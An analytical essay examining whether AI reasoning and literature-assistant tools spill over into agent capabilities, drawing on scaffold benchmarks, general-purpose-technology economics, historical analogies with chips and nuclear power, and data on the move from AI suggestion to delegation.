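Techniques built for agents also reach assistants. Anthropic turned the machinery of Claude Code into the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents, and describes it as suitable for coding and other tasks that need tools. Towards AI's *TAI #191* reports that Claude Code evolved into Cowork, a product for people who don't write software. A research assistant built with the kit would benefit from work that Anthropic did for programmers.

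### How much the scaffold contributes

How much these transfers matter depends on how much of an agent's performance comes from its scaffold rather than its model. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested both on CORE-Bench, where an agent has to reproduce a published result from the paper's code and data. GPT-5.4 solved 51.3% of 39 tasks in a scaffold called CORE-Agent and 94.9% in OpenAI's Codex. Models in CORE-Agent more often rewrote the original code, which worked 68% of the time, while fixing the specific fault worked 95% of the time. Yet Opus 4.6 solved every task in CORE-Agent, so a scaffold that works poorly with one model can work very well with another.

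Other comparisons use versions of SWE-bench, a software-repair test. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compiles published scores. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses entries on the public leaderboard, and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tests three models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks.

| Comparison | Same model, different scaffolds | Same scaffold, different models |
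|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench (Nadgir and colleagues) | 44 points for GPT-5.4 | 18 points from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified, published scores (*From Question Answering to Task Completion*) | 20 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4 |
| SWE-bench Verified, leaderboard (Liu and colleagues) | 15.6 points (median) | 12.0 points (median) |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 (Dan and colleagues) | 0.9 to 7.5 points | 6.1 to 12.5 points |
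| BrowseComp (Anthropic) | 16 points for Opus 4.6 | 41 points from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.6 |

Both effects can be large, and neither is always larger. The leaderboard figures are the least reliable, because teams chose their own combinations and put different amounts of effort into them. The small scaffold effects on SWE-Bench Pro V2 partly reflect how easy the test has become, since most scores are above 90%. Even there, the scaffold could change token use a lot. The model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

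Adding one more technique to a decent scaffold would also help less than the gap between good and bad scaffolds suggests. METR (2026), which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, compared commercial coding scaffolds with its own general ones. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat a very simple loop in 50.7% of samples with Opus 4.5, and Codex beat METR's scaffold in 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant. The work that went into Claude Code gave no measurable advantage on these tasks, so a single technique borrowed from a literature assistant probably wouldn't either.

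### Whether new models absorb the scaffold

Some parts of a scaffold quickly become unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early when its context window seemed nearly full, so Anthropic's engineers had their software restart it with handover notes. Opus 4.5, released about two months later, mostly didn't have the problem, and the engineer who built the video-game system dropped the restarts. Opus 4.6 then removed the need to divide the programming into stages.

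On a larger scale, published scores also seem to show that the choice of scaffold matters less with newer models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified varied by 20 points depending on the scaffold, but the scores for Opus 4 and 4.5 were within about 4 points of each other. A scaffold of roughly 100 lines of code reached 76.8% with Opus 4.5, and a far more elaborate one reached 77.6%. Some of the narrowing may be because the newer comparison covers only three scaffolds and leaves out the one that did worst with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

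Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested the idea more directly and found evidence against it. Before collecting data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, and then ran five models in three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed the score of Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model in the study, by 28 points, the largest gap for any model. The gap for GPT-5.5 was only 6 points. The 28-point figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures halves the gap. One scaffold also had different web tools from the other two. The exact size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but the study does not support a general rule that better models need less scaffolding.

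Anthropic's engineer reached a similar view after removing parts of the video-game system one at a time. With Opus 4.6, the tester added nothing on tasks the model could already do reliably, but it still caught missing features on harder ones. The engineer concluded that as models improve, the useful scaffolds change but their range doesn't shrink.

The evidence shows that many individual fixes are short-lived, but not that scaffolding as a whole is losing importance. If the maker of a literature assistant works around a weakness in this year's model, agents may benefit for only a few months. A more general idea can have a lasting effect because laboratories can train it into every later model, as they did with step-by-step reasoning. The techniques that matter most for general acceleration are therefore likely to be those that scaffolds no longer need because models have learned them.

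### Features that serve only a human reader

Some features help only because a person is looking at the screen. Loom, the branching-text tool in *Cyborgism*, shows several continuations side by side. An agent has no use for that view, but it can also generate alternatives and choose between them. janus describes a person generating from a few to more than a hundred continuations, selecting one and continuing from it. WebGPT similarly generated 64 answers, but used a model to select one. Triframe, one of METR's scaffolds, has some copies of the model propose actions and others rate them before every action.

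Displaying sources transfers even less directly. A highlighted quotation next to a claim saves a reader time, but an agent can read the text again. In WebGPT, people used a graphical browser, while the model received the same pages as plain text. But the references did help to train WebGPT, because people used them to judge its answers. A feature for human readers can therefore reach agents if a developer trains them on the readers' judgements.

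Loom also shades each token according to the model's score for it, which helps a person see where the model was unsure. An agent doesn't need the shading, but it could use a reliable estimate of its own confidence to decide when to check its work. Current agents don't seem to have one. Nadgir and colleagues asked five agents how confident they were after each task. Their average confidence was 32%, although they had passed 93% of the time, and it was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is a rough test because there were so few wrong answers. Still, a product that improved a model's calibration could help agents considerably, while a clearer display of uncertainty would help only people.

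Habits that suit an assistant can hinder an agent. METR found that GPT-5, running in Codex with no user present, often ended its work by offering to do more.

A company that wants to help people without helping agents therefore has the most room to do so in its interface, such as the steps that Elicit lets users inspect and edit. The value of such features is harder to show. Elicit's own test, for example, scored only the AI's answers, so it couldn't measure what a person gains from seeing the steps.

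## Earlier technologies in which one use paid for another

In economics, a general-purpose technology is one that many industries build on, such as electric power or semiconductors. A frontier model that serves both literature assistants and coding agents fits that description. *General Purpose Technologies* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1995) models how the users of such a technology affect one another through it.

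### How applications improve a shared technology

In the model, one supplier sells the shared technology to many applications. Let z be the quality of the shared technology and Tₐ the quality of application a. The supplier decides how much research to do on z, and each application's developers decide how much to do on their own Tₐ. Two relations connect these decisions:

- Tₐ = rₐ(z), which rises with z. Developers do more to improve an application when the technology underneath it is better, because the same work then earns more.
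- z = R(T₁, T₂, …), which rises with every T. The supplier does more to improve the technology when applications are better, because better applications buy more of it.

An improvement in one application can therefore lead to improvements in all the others. If a literature assistant gets better and its developer buys more tokens, the laboratory has more reason to improve its model, and a better model gives the developers of coding agents more reason to improve them. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg treat this spillover as a benefit and conclude that everyone invests too little, because nobody earns anything from what the others gain. Critics of reasoning tools accept the same mechanism but count some of the spillover as harm.

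A simple version shows that a small application can gain a lot from the shared technology while adding very little to it. Suppose application a buys xₐz units, where z is the technology's quality, the supplier earns a fixed margin m on each unit, and research costs kz²/2. The supplier's profit is m(x₁ + x₂ + …)z − kz²/2, which is highest when z = m(x₁ + x₂ + …)/k. Quality is then proportional to total demand. If an application with 1% of the demand doubled its xₐ, z would rise by only 1%. If the application were a company that spends $10 million a year on Claude, about 0.015% of Anthropic's revenue, z would rise by about 0.015%. But if z doubled for some other reason, even the smallest application would run on a technology twice as good.

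A small application can still be decisive if its purchases take the supplier past a threshold, such as a lender's revenue target or the cost of a new factory, or if it arrives before any others. *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Helpman and Trajtenberg, 1996) extended the theory to industries that adopt a technology one after another, with the transistor as its example, and analysed how the order of adoption affects welfare.

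### Missiles, spacecraft and integrated circuits

An integrated circuit puts several transistors and the connections between them on one piece of silicon. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments made one by hand in September 1958, and the following year Robert Noyce of Fairchild worked out how to manufacture them. Integrated circuits sold poorly at first because they cost so much. Electronics World (1965), a trade magazine, reported that many components had cost over $100, which discouraged industrial and consumer use.

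Missile and spacecraft designers could justify such prices because integrated circuits were smaller and lighter than separate transistors and used less power. The Apollo spacecraft's computer and the guidance computer of the Air Force's Minuteman II missile both needed them. Texas Instruments won a contract in autumn 1962 to develop 13 custom circuits for the missile, and by 1965 the Minuteman programme had overtaken Apollo as the largest single buyer of integrated circuits, according to the Computer History Museum.

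*The Integrated Circuit*, from History of Computer Communications, reproduces economist Richard Nelson's figures for American shipments. Subtracting government purchases from the total gives sales to all other buyers.

| Year | Total shipments ($ millions) | To the US government ($ millions) | Government share | To other buyers ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 0 |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 94% | 1 |
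| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% | 6 |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 72% | 22 |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% | 70 |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 43% | 130 |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% | 197 |

In 1963, engineers were still arguing about whether integrated circuits were the right solution. Government orders largely settled the argument, because producing in volume cut costs and showed that the circuits were reliable. In 1964 a new company, Scientific Data Systems, shipped the first commercial computer with integrated circuits. By late 1965, an industrial buyer could get a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit, for a dollar.

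Without missiles and Apollo, the integrated circuit would still have existed, since both inventors' companies applied for patents before Kennedy's announcement. But commercial computers would probably have used separate transistors for longer, and the table allows a crude estimate of the delay. By the end of 1964 manufacturers had sold $61 million worth of circuits, $54 million of it to the government. Other buyers' total spending didn't reach $61 million until about the middle of 1966, a year and a half later. The real delay might have been longer, because those buyers came only after government orders had brought prices down, or shorter, because a dollar bought far more circuits in 1966 than in 1963. Either way, the government's money was decisive for only a few years, since by 1967 most sales went to other buyers.

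### Video games and deep learning

A computer drawing a video game has to do similar arithmetic for a huge number of points on the screen, many times a second. Graphics chips, or GPUs, do these calculations in parallel. A neural network also needs many similar multiplications, so a chip that is good at games is potentially good at AI.

Early GPUs could only draw images. According to SIGGRAPH's *The History of AI Cuts Through Visual Computing* (2026), this changed in about 2001, when chips began to run programmable shaders, small programs that calculate the position or colour of points in an image. Scientists could then use a GPU for other work by writing their calculations as shaders. *Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit (GPU)* (Dally, Keckler and Kirk, 2021) describes hardware that manufacturers later added for these users to simplify programming, make arithmetic more precise and improve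 resilience to errors, among other things. Nvidia, the leading GPU maker, also developed CUDA, software for running general programs on its chips.

In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and convinced many researchers that deep learning worked. Its developers had trained it on two gaming graphics cards. Nvidia's *2013 Annual Review* (2013) recounts that the company's new chips in 2012 went first to gamers and then to scientists, including the builders of a supercomputer that used 18,688 of the chips.

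Years later, gaming still provided most of Nvidia's revenue. In the year to January 2016 it brought in $2.8 billion, or 56%, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2017 Results*. Data centres brought in $339 million, or 7%, and only part of that was for AI. Nvidia kept about 56 cents of each dollar of revenue after production costs. If data-centre sales had a similar margin, they earned roughly $190 million, enough to cover 9% of the company's $2.1 billion in research, sales and other operating expenses. Gaming remained the largest source of revenue until 2022, according to The Irish Times' *Nvidia played its way to the domination of AI* (2023).

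Deep learning research would have continued without video games, but it would have cost much more. In 2012 Google trained a large network on 16,000 ordinary processor cores. The next year a group led from Stanford trained one of similar size on three machines with GPUs. Without cheap gaming GPUs, a few rich companies would probably have done most of the early work, and the two students in Toronto who built AlexNet might not have been able to. Someone would presumably have built special chips for neural networks eventually, but AlexNet's success made the case for them much stronger.

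Gamers helped fund AI without intending to, but only the games industry as a whole was large enough to matter. A single game that persuaded 100,000 people to buy a $300 graphics card would have added about 1% to Nvidia's gaming revenue for the year to January 2016.

### Nuclear power and nuclear weapons

The military was the first to fund nuclear technology. The United States built its first large reactors and enrichment plants to make bombs, so weapons accounted for practically all of the early demand. The first reactor to supply an electricity grid started up in the Soviet Union in 1954. After that, governments worried mainly about the opposite effect, that countries would use civil power programmes to make weapons.

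The worry is reasonable, because nuclear power and nuclear weapons share equipment. Fuel for most power reactors contains about 3–5% uranium-235, the isotope that splits most easily, and weapons usually need about 90%. The same centrifuges can produce both. Reprocessing plants, which recover plutonium from used reactor fuel, can also supply either use. Under safeguards meant to keep the two uses apart, a country declares its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check the declarations and use seals and cameras to detect any removal.

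*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) compared nuclear energy and weapons programmes between 1954 and 2000. Of the more than 15 countries that have pursued nuclear weapons since the first power reactor started up, only five (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan) did so after starting an energy programme, according to *Nuclear energy programs do not increase likelihood of proliferation, study finds* (2017). Most countries that wanted nuclear weapons evidently didn't need a power industry first.

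Miller agrees that a nuclear energy programme makes a country technically more able to build weapons. But it also makes a secret weapons project easier for foreign intelligence services to notice, and a country that relies on imported reactors and fuel could damage its electricity supply by provoking sanctions. In a policy brief for the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, Miller warns that the threat of sanctions is weakening as the American nuclear industry declines, because the United States has less trade to withhold.

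Critics think that supporters of nuclear power have stretched these findings. CleanTechnica's *Self-Styled "Pro-Nuclear Environmentalists" In Denial About Connections Between Nuclear Power & Weapons* cites a finding that countries with an energy programme, defined as having a power reactor in operation or under construction, are more than twice as likely to start a weapons programme in any given year. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, adds that South Korea's power industry gave the country a reason to seek reprocessing technology while it was secretly pursuing weapons.

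The doubled risk doesn't prove that reactors cause weapons programmes, since countries with reactors also tend to have more money and engineers. The risk can also be small even when doubled. But the figure makes it hard to claim that nuclear power prevents proliferation. Miller's evidence better supports the view that the link is weak, partly because governments worked to weaken it.

### When one use pays for another

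The American government and the gamers mattered because nobody else was ready to pay. Integrated circuits had no commercial market in 1962, and data-centre customers could have covered only a small part of Nvidia's costs in 2016. A company that sells a reasoning tool today is joining an existing market. Even if the company closed and none of its customers moved to a rival tool, coding agents and thousands of other products would still give the laboratories reason to train the next model.

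Gamers no longer have this kind of importance to Nvidia. In the quarter to October 2026, data centres brought in $107.6 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in revenue. Everything else, including gaming, brought in 7%. If every gamer stopped buying, Nvidia would still develop its next AI chip. The maker of a literature assistant is in much the same position with frontier models, and its share of demand is far smaller than gaming's.

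However, the critics have a stronger case than the history suggests, because adapting these earlier technologies to a new use took work. Researchers spent years writing calculations as graphics operations before Nvidia made its chips easy to program, and Texas Instruments' missile contract was for custom circuits. Frontier models need no such adaptation, so agents can immediately use any improvement that payments for reasoning tools fund.

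Suppliers of shared technologies have differed in how much they could control who used them. Anyone could buy the type of graphics card used to train AlexNet, and the United States didn't restrict exports of advanced AI chips until 2022. Nuclear suppliers had much more control, because they could refuse to sell reactors and fuel. An AI laboratory can similarly cut off a customer's access to its API, but it can't stop people from using an open-weight model they have already downloaded.

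But nuclear safeguards restrain the customer, while critics of reasoning tools worry mostly about the supplier. A laboratory could monitor every literature assistant perfectly and still spend the revenue on training better agents. An enforceable limit on the laboratory's own research, such as the cap on computing for capabilities research that Larsen and Dean propose, would be a closer equivalent to safeguards.

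The comparison with early chip buyers would be stronger for general chat assistants, especially in their first years. OpenAI began selling ChatGPT subscriptions in early 2023, when agents could rarely finish a long task and few businesses had reason to pay for them. People who used ChatGPT to think through problems may have been an important source of income for OpenAI at that time, as the Air Force was for Texas Instruments. Revenue figures for 2023 and 2024, broken down by use, could show whether they were.

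Buyers of a specialist tool could also be important early customers if they needed a capability that nobody else would pay for. Suppose a group of governments wanted reliable forecasts of events ten years away and offered a laboratory $2 billion to develop a model that could produce them. That would be only about 3% of Anthropic's annual revenue, but it might cover the whole cost of developing the capability. If the same model then helped agents make long-term plans, the governments would also have funded that improvement in agents.

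## Whether general capability can be steered toward reasoning support

The more closely AI abilities rise together, the harder it would be for those governments to pay for better forecasts without also paying for better agents. If a single underlying ability drives all of them, a push to build reasoning tools can't change the order in which abilities arrive. Researchers have looked for such an ability by checking how well one number per model summarizes its scores on many benchmarks.

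### Reducing many scores to one

Suppose five models take two tests, one on reading research papers and one on coding. All the scores are invented.

| Model | Released | Paper reading | Coding | Average | Reading minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 | 30 | 40 | 35 | −5 |
| B | 2024 | 40 | 30 | 35 | +5 |
| C | 2025 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| D | 2026 | 60 | 70 | 65 | −5 |
| E | 2026 | 70 | 60 | 65 | +5 |

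The mean of all ten scores is 50. Subtracting 50 from each score, squaring the results and adding them up gives 2,000, a measure of how much the scores vary. Doing the same after replacing both of a model's scores with their average gives 1,800. One number per model therefore accounts for 90% of the variation, and the other 10% comes from differences between each model's reading and coding scores.

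Principal component analysis does this for any number of tests. It finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much variation as possible (here, one with equal weights), then repeats this on the remaining variation. The result depends on the correlations between tests. A correlation is 1 when two sets of scores, plotted against each other, fall on a rising straight line, and 0 when they have no linear relationship. If every pair among K tests has the same positive correlation r, the largest component accounts for (1 + (K − 1)r)/K of the variation. Reading and coding have a correlation of 0.8 here, so the formula gives (1 + 0.8)/2, or 90% again.

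Even an average that accounts for 90% of the variation in scores leaves room for steering. D and E came out in the same year and have the same average, yet E scores 10 points higher at reading papers. The average accounts for so much mainly because the 2026 models score higher than the 2024 models on everything, and it would explain none of the difference between D and E.

### The general factor in real scores

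Real data have gaps because few models have been tested on every benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, and Epoch AI fills the gaps by estimating each benchmark's difficulty from models that were also tested on other benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) describes the method. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))), which is 50% when capability equals difficulty.

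Epoch AI set the scale of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, their expected scores would be 27% and 73%. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can have a low ECI and still be very good in its own field.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the scores behind the index. The largest component, which Epoch calls general capability, accounts for about half the variation. Science questions, coding and competition mathematics have similar positive weights in it. The next component is only borderline distinguishable from noise. It favours agentic tasks over vision and mathematics, and the five models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude.

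Other studies find a larger general factor. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 12 benchmarks from a public leaderboard and found that the largest component accounted for 79.4% of the variation. Their average correlation was 0.79, for which the formula above gives 81%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for ten benchmarks, but its data come from the same leaderboard, so it provides little independent confirmation. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70% on a different dataset.

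Researchers disagree more about how many factors there are. A common rule keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size. By this rule, Zhu's data support one factor, and the *Cost-Efficient Estimation* data support up to three. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found support for five factors in data from an older leaderboard of open models.

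Zhu also measured how much is lost by summarizing benchmark scores in a single number. Four of the 12 benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks with software tools. Zhu hid each of these four in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11. The average of those 11 accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors accounted for 81%. Roughly a fifth remained unexplained, some of it presumably noise. The small advantage of three factors reversed when Zhu used a different family of statistical methods.

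The four work benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had chosen in advance. This slightly weakens the hope that reasoning support is a distinct ability, since professional work also looked like a good candidate for one.

But part of the general factor reflects the passage of time, as in the invented table. Release date accounted for about half the variation in Zhu's general factor. Controlling for release date cut the factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the margin of error includes no fall.

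The general factor may also be weakening. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) compared models' scores on four benchmarks over time. The largest component accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onward, when laboratories began to train models to reason at length. This is weak evidence of a lasting change, because the later group contains only four models and some of the tests had become too easy to separate them well.

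### Why the scores rise together

Epoch describes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and a developer can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay for work on each because customers want them all. A push towards reasoning support could achieve little in the deep world but a lot in the contingent one, where judgement would improve only if somebody paid for work on it.

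The Claude component is some evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models improved there without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares each model's general score with its scores in the two fields. Claude's advantage in software has lasted through most generations, but its deficit in mathematics may be closing, since the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general scores.

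So a developer can shift the balance of a model's abilities, at least modestly and for a few generations. But Anthropic did this with a frontier laboratory's budget and control over training. The maker of a literature assistant has neither, and can only change the scaffolding and interface around a model or try to persuade a laboratory to change what it trains for. The benchmark studies can't measure what a better interface adds, because they score models without a person using them.

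### Safetywashing and its successors

In 2024 Ren, Basart and colleagues used a general factor to check claims of progress in AI safety. Their paper, *Safetywashing*, is named for the practice of presenting gains in general capability as gains in safety. They calculated a capability score for each model from the largest principal component of models' results on standard benchmarks, then measured how closely that score correlated with results on each safety benchmark. A high correlation suggested that ordinary progress would raise the safety score even without safety research. Many safety benchmarks, including a popular test of truthfulness, correlated closely with capability, but resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model break its rules) did not.

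The same check is useful for reasoning tools. If scores on a benchmark for literature assistants rise in step with general capability, a funder who pays to raise them may be paying for an improvement that would have come with the next model anyway.

However, a high correlation doesn't prove that steering is impossible. Paper reading and coding correlate at 0.8 in the invented table, so this method would treat progress in reading as mostly general progress. Yet E's developer achieved a reading score 10 points higher than D's, with the same average across tasks.

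Zhu proposes two tests that partly deal with this problem. The builder of a new forecasting benchmark, for example, would remove the effect of release date from every set of scores and check whether forecasting still separates from the general factor. The builder would then hide the forecasting scores and check whether several factors predict them better than one overall average does. A benchmark that fails both tests mostly measures the general trend again.

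Neither test works for an ability that only one benchmark in the set measures. Zhu says that such a benchmark needs outside evidence, such as how well its scores predict performance on real work. Judging conflicting evidence may well be such an ability. None of the 12 benchmarks with the largest weights in Epoch's general component requires a forecast or a policy recommendation.

### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

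Reinforcement learning suits programming and mathematics because software can score the answers in moments, but nobody can quickly score a choice of research direction. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Their first tests of open-ended research had frontier agents write papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected.

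Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete and added longer, more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. On METR's earlier tasks, the length of task that frontier models could complete had been doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

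These results show a gap, but a single round of tests can't show that it is growing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) has some evidence about the trend. It uses ECI scores to estimate the length of task that models should complete 80% of the time. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal measurements on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicted. But real work also differs from benchmarks in ways other than its need for judgement, such as missing context and unclear instructions.

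Judgement may lag because laboratories have put their effort into tasks that software can score, in which case deliberate work on judgement could improve it a lot. It may also lag because nobody knows how to score it, and then extra effort might achieve little. Both explanations are probably partly true, and the balance will differ across kinds of reasoning.

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* compares several kinds of reasoning support. Forecasting has a clear measure of success, so AI-run research could improve it without much danger of optimising for the wrong thing. This danger is greatest for conceptual research, because people are poor at judging it in the moment, and a system trained on their approval could become persuasive instead of accurate. Developers can use human judges for now, but Forethought expects this to become relatively more expensive as AI does more of the other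 work.

### What a deliberate push would work on

Forethought concluded that many reasoning tools need development effort more than they need better models. If so, steering general capability toward reasoning support may be easier now than it was in 2024. Builders can supply that effort without waiting for anyone to change a frontier model.

Lukas Finnveden's 2024 essay for Forethought focuses more on the models themselves. Besides contrasting understanding the world with building technology, Finnveden wants AI to be better at persuading people of true claims than at persuading them of claims regardless of truth. He also wants developers to be able to use everything a model has learned. For example, a model trained to predict the stock market might learn many interesting things about the economy, while its developer saw only a list of prices.

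For both aims he recommends research on scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people check work they couldn't have done themselves. A person might break a long argument into small claims and check a few of them. These methods help most where feedback is poor, so they should help policy analysis more than coding. They could plausibly produce a differential benefit this way, although the same methods could help a laboratory train agents for open-ended work.

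Finnveden's plan for long-range forecasting is one way developers might work around missing feedback. He wants AI systems to write and score forecasting questions. They could write enough questions about tomorrow's news to train a model directly. Questions about the next 1 to 12 months provide less data, but enough to learn which kinds of argument tend to produce accurate forecasts. Those lessons could then guide forecasts of events too many years away to wait for the answers. People would need to understand the lessons, such as how reliable arguments from analogy are, to judge whether they still apply.

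Another way to get data is to train a model only on text from before a certain date and ask it about later events. This is hard because websites revise old articles, and the revisions can reveal what happened next. One team avoided the problem by using only a few websites with dependable dates, which left out most of the web. Finnveden suggests training a model on text in chronological order, so that developers could test it at many points in history. A laboratory would have to decide to do this before starting an expensive training run, and would need to confirm in small trials that it didn't make the model worse.

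Finnveden's demanding standard for products would exclude a tool that only automates highly structured literature reviews, such as finding and combining randomised medical trials, because somebody could perfect it without much improving wider strategic work. Many commercial research assistants began with similar tasks.

### When the next model can do it anyway

Finnveden prefers durable projects because he expects a lot of work on reasoning tools to stop mattering within a couple of years. He thinks methods that use more computing power will overtake some of it (the "bitter lesson" of AI research), and companies' own work on agents and synthetic training data will overtake more.

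The objection is easier to weigh if the benefit is measured as a lead in months. Suppose general models gain 2 points a month on a forecasting test, and a deliberate project adds 6 points to the best model available when it finishes, giving it a three-month lead. That lead lasts if the project's method also adds 6 points to every later model, but if the next general model has already learned what the project supplied, the lead ends when that model comes out.

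The general factor makes the second outcome more likely for abilities that benchmarks already cover, such as answering questions about a paper. The project would have a better chance of a lasting lead on open-ended judgement, provided it found a way to measure success.

A three-month lead can still be useful if an important decision falls within it. If the tool would improve one of a government's decisions about every two years, the lead has roughly a one-in-eight chance of covering such a decision. The chance that at least one user faces such a decision during the lead is much higher if dozens of governments and AI companies use the tool. Forethought argues that the order in which abilities arrive may matter more when AI progress is fast. A lead of a few months would then also cover more of that progress.

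Some work also takes a fixed amount of calendar time, so an early start keeps its value even after general models catch up. If officials want a year of results before they rely on a forecasting service, a service that starts three months earlier will qualify three months earlier. Its record would be less convincing if it had changed models in the meantime, as companies that build on an API often do. Collecting examples of wise decisions and recording how researchers discuss their work also take time, so Forethought recommends starting both now.

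The same head start can do harm if the early tool is bad. People tend to trust tools that others already use, so a mediocre fact-checking service could keep its users after better ones appear, especially if it recommends itself. Forethought therefore wants outsiders to be able to inspect how such tools reach their answers. It doesn't advise careful builders to hold back, because some tool will be first anyway, and its builder may be less worried about the problem.

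## The move from suggestion to delegation, 2023 to 2026

A tool that helps people reason can lose that purpose when its maker redesigns it. Between 2023 and 2026, several of the best-known AI assistants became agents. Their users went from taking suggestions step by step to delegating, handing over a whole task and checking the result. Coding tools changed first and are the best documented.

### How coding assistants became agents

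In 2022, when a programmer was adding a password reset feature to a website, GitHub Copilot would offer to finish the line they were typing. By 2026, the programmer could describe the feature in a sentence, do something else, and come back to a finished change. Each stage in between removed a step of human work.

| Stage | Early examples | What the programmer stops doing | What the programmer still does |
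|---|---|---|---|
| Line completion | GitHub Copilot, general release in June 2022 | Typing routine code | Decides what each line should do and accepts or rejects every suggestion |
| Chat in the editor | Cursor and Copilot Chat, 2023 | Searching manuals and forums | Asks the questions and puts the answers in the right place |
| Multi-file edits | Cursor and Copilot, 2024 | Finding every file that a change affects | Reviews the edits and runs the program |
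| Background agents | Google's Jules and Copilot's coding agent, May 2025 | Running tests, reading errors and trying again | Describes the task and reviews the result |
| Teams of agents | Cursor's experiments, 2026 | Dividing up a large project and combining the parts | Specifies the project and judges the whole |

The stages overlapped. Cognition announced Devin in March 2024, when most programmers were still using completion and chat.

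Cursor went through all five stages. Four MIT classmates founded the company behind it in 2022, according to Contrary Research. The investment-research firm Sacra still titled an analysis *Cursor bets on developer augmentation* after agents had arrived. In April 2026 the company released Cursor 3, with a new interface based on the idea that developers spend more time directing agents than editing code, though users can still switch back to the older editor (InfoQ, 2026). By July, *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) was comparing two teams of Cursor's agents that had each built SQLite, a widely used database, from scratch. The better-coordinated team produced similar quality at a fraction of the cost.

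Office and research products have since moved toward delegation too. Claude was a chatbot in 2023, and since January 2026 Anthropic has also offered Cowork, which works through a user's files and delivers finished documents. Research tools such as Gemini Deep Research took over some of the thinking as well as the writing. In Feng and colleagues' research example, a user at level 2 (collaborator) hands the reading to the agent but keeps the hypotheses and data analysis, and can edit the agent's work directly. At level 3 the agent also drafts the research questions. The user can comment, pause the work or ask for changes, but may have no way to take over.

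### What the usage figures count

Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude. A classifier sorts each conversation into one of five types, two of which count as automation. In a "directive" conversation, the user hands over a complete task, such as translating a document. In a "feedback loop", the user asks for a result and then for corrections, such as making an email more casual. The other three types, which count as augmentation, are working on a task together, learning something, and getting feedback on one's own work.

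| Conversations from | Augmented share on Claude.ai | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 57% | |
| August 2025 | 47% | Directive conversations had risen from 27% to 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | New features, including file creation |
| February 2026 | 53% | More casual users had signed up |

The September 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Economic Index* is the source for the rise in directive conversations. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) gives the early figure, and PPC Land gives the latest. The 47% is calculated from Anthropic's report that the November share was five points higher than in the previous edition.

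In these numbers, delegation rose sharply in 2025 and then partly fell back. They probably understate delegation overall, because coding has been moving from Claude.ai to the API, where Claude Code makes up a growing share, according to The Decoder. Suppose 50 of 100 conversations on Claude.ai are automated, and 10 of those 50 move to Claude Code. The automated share on Claude.ai falls from 50% to 44%, even though people delegate as much as before. The measure also counts a one-line translation the same as an eight-hour programming job.

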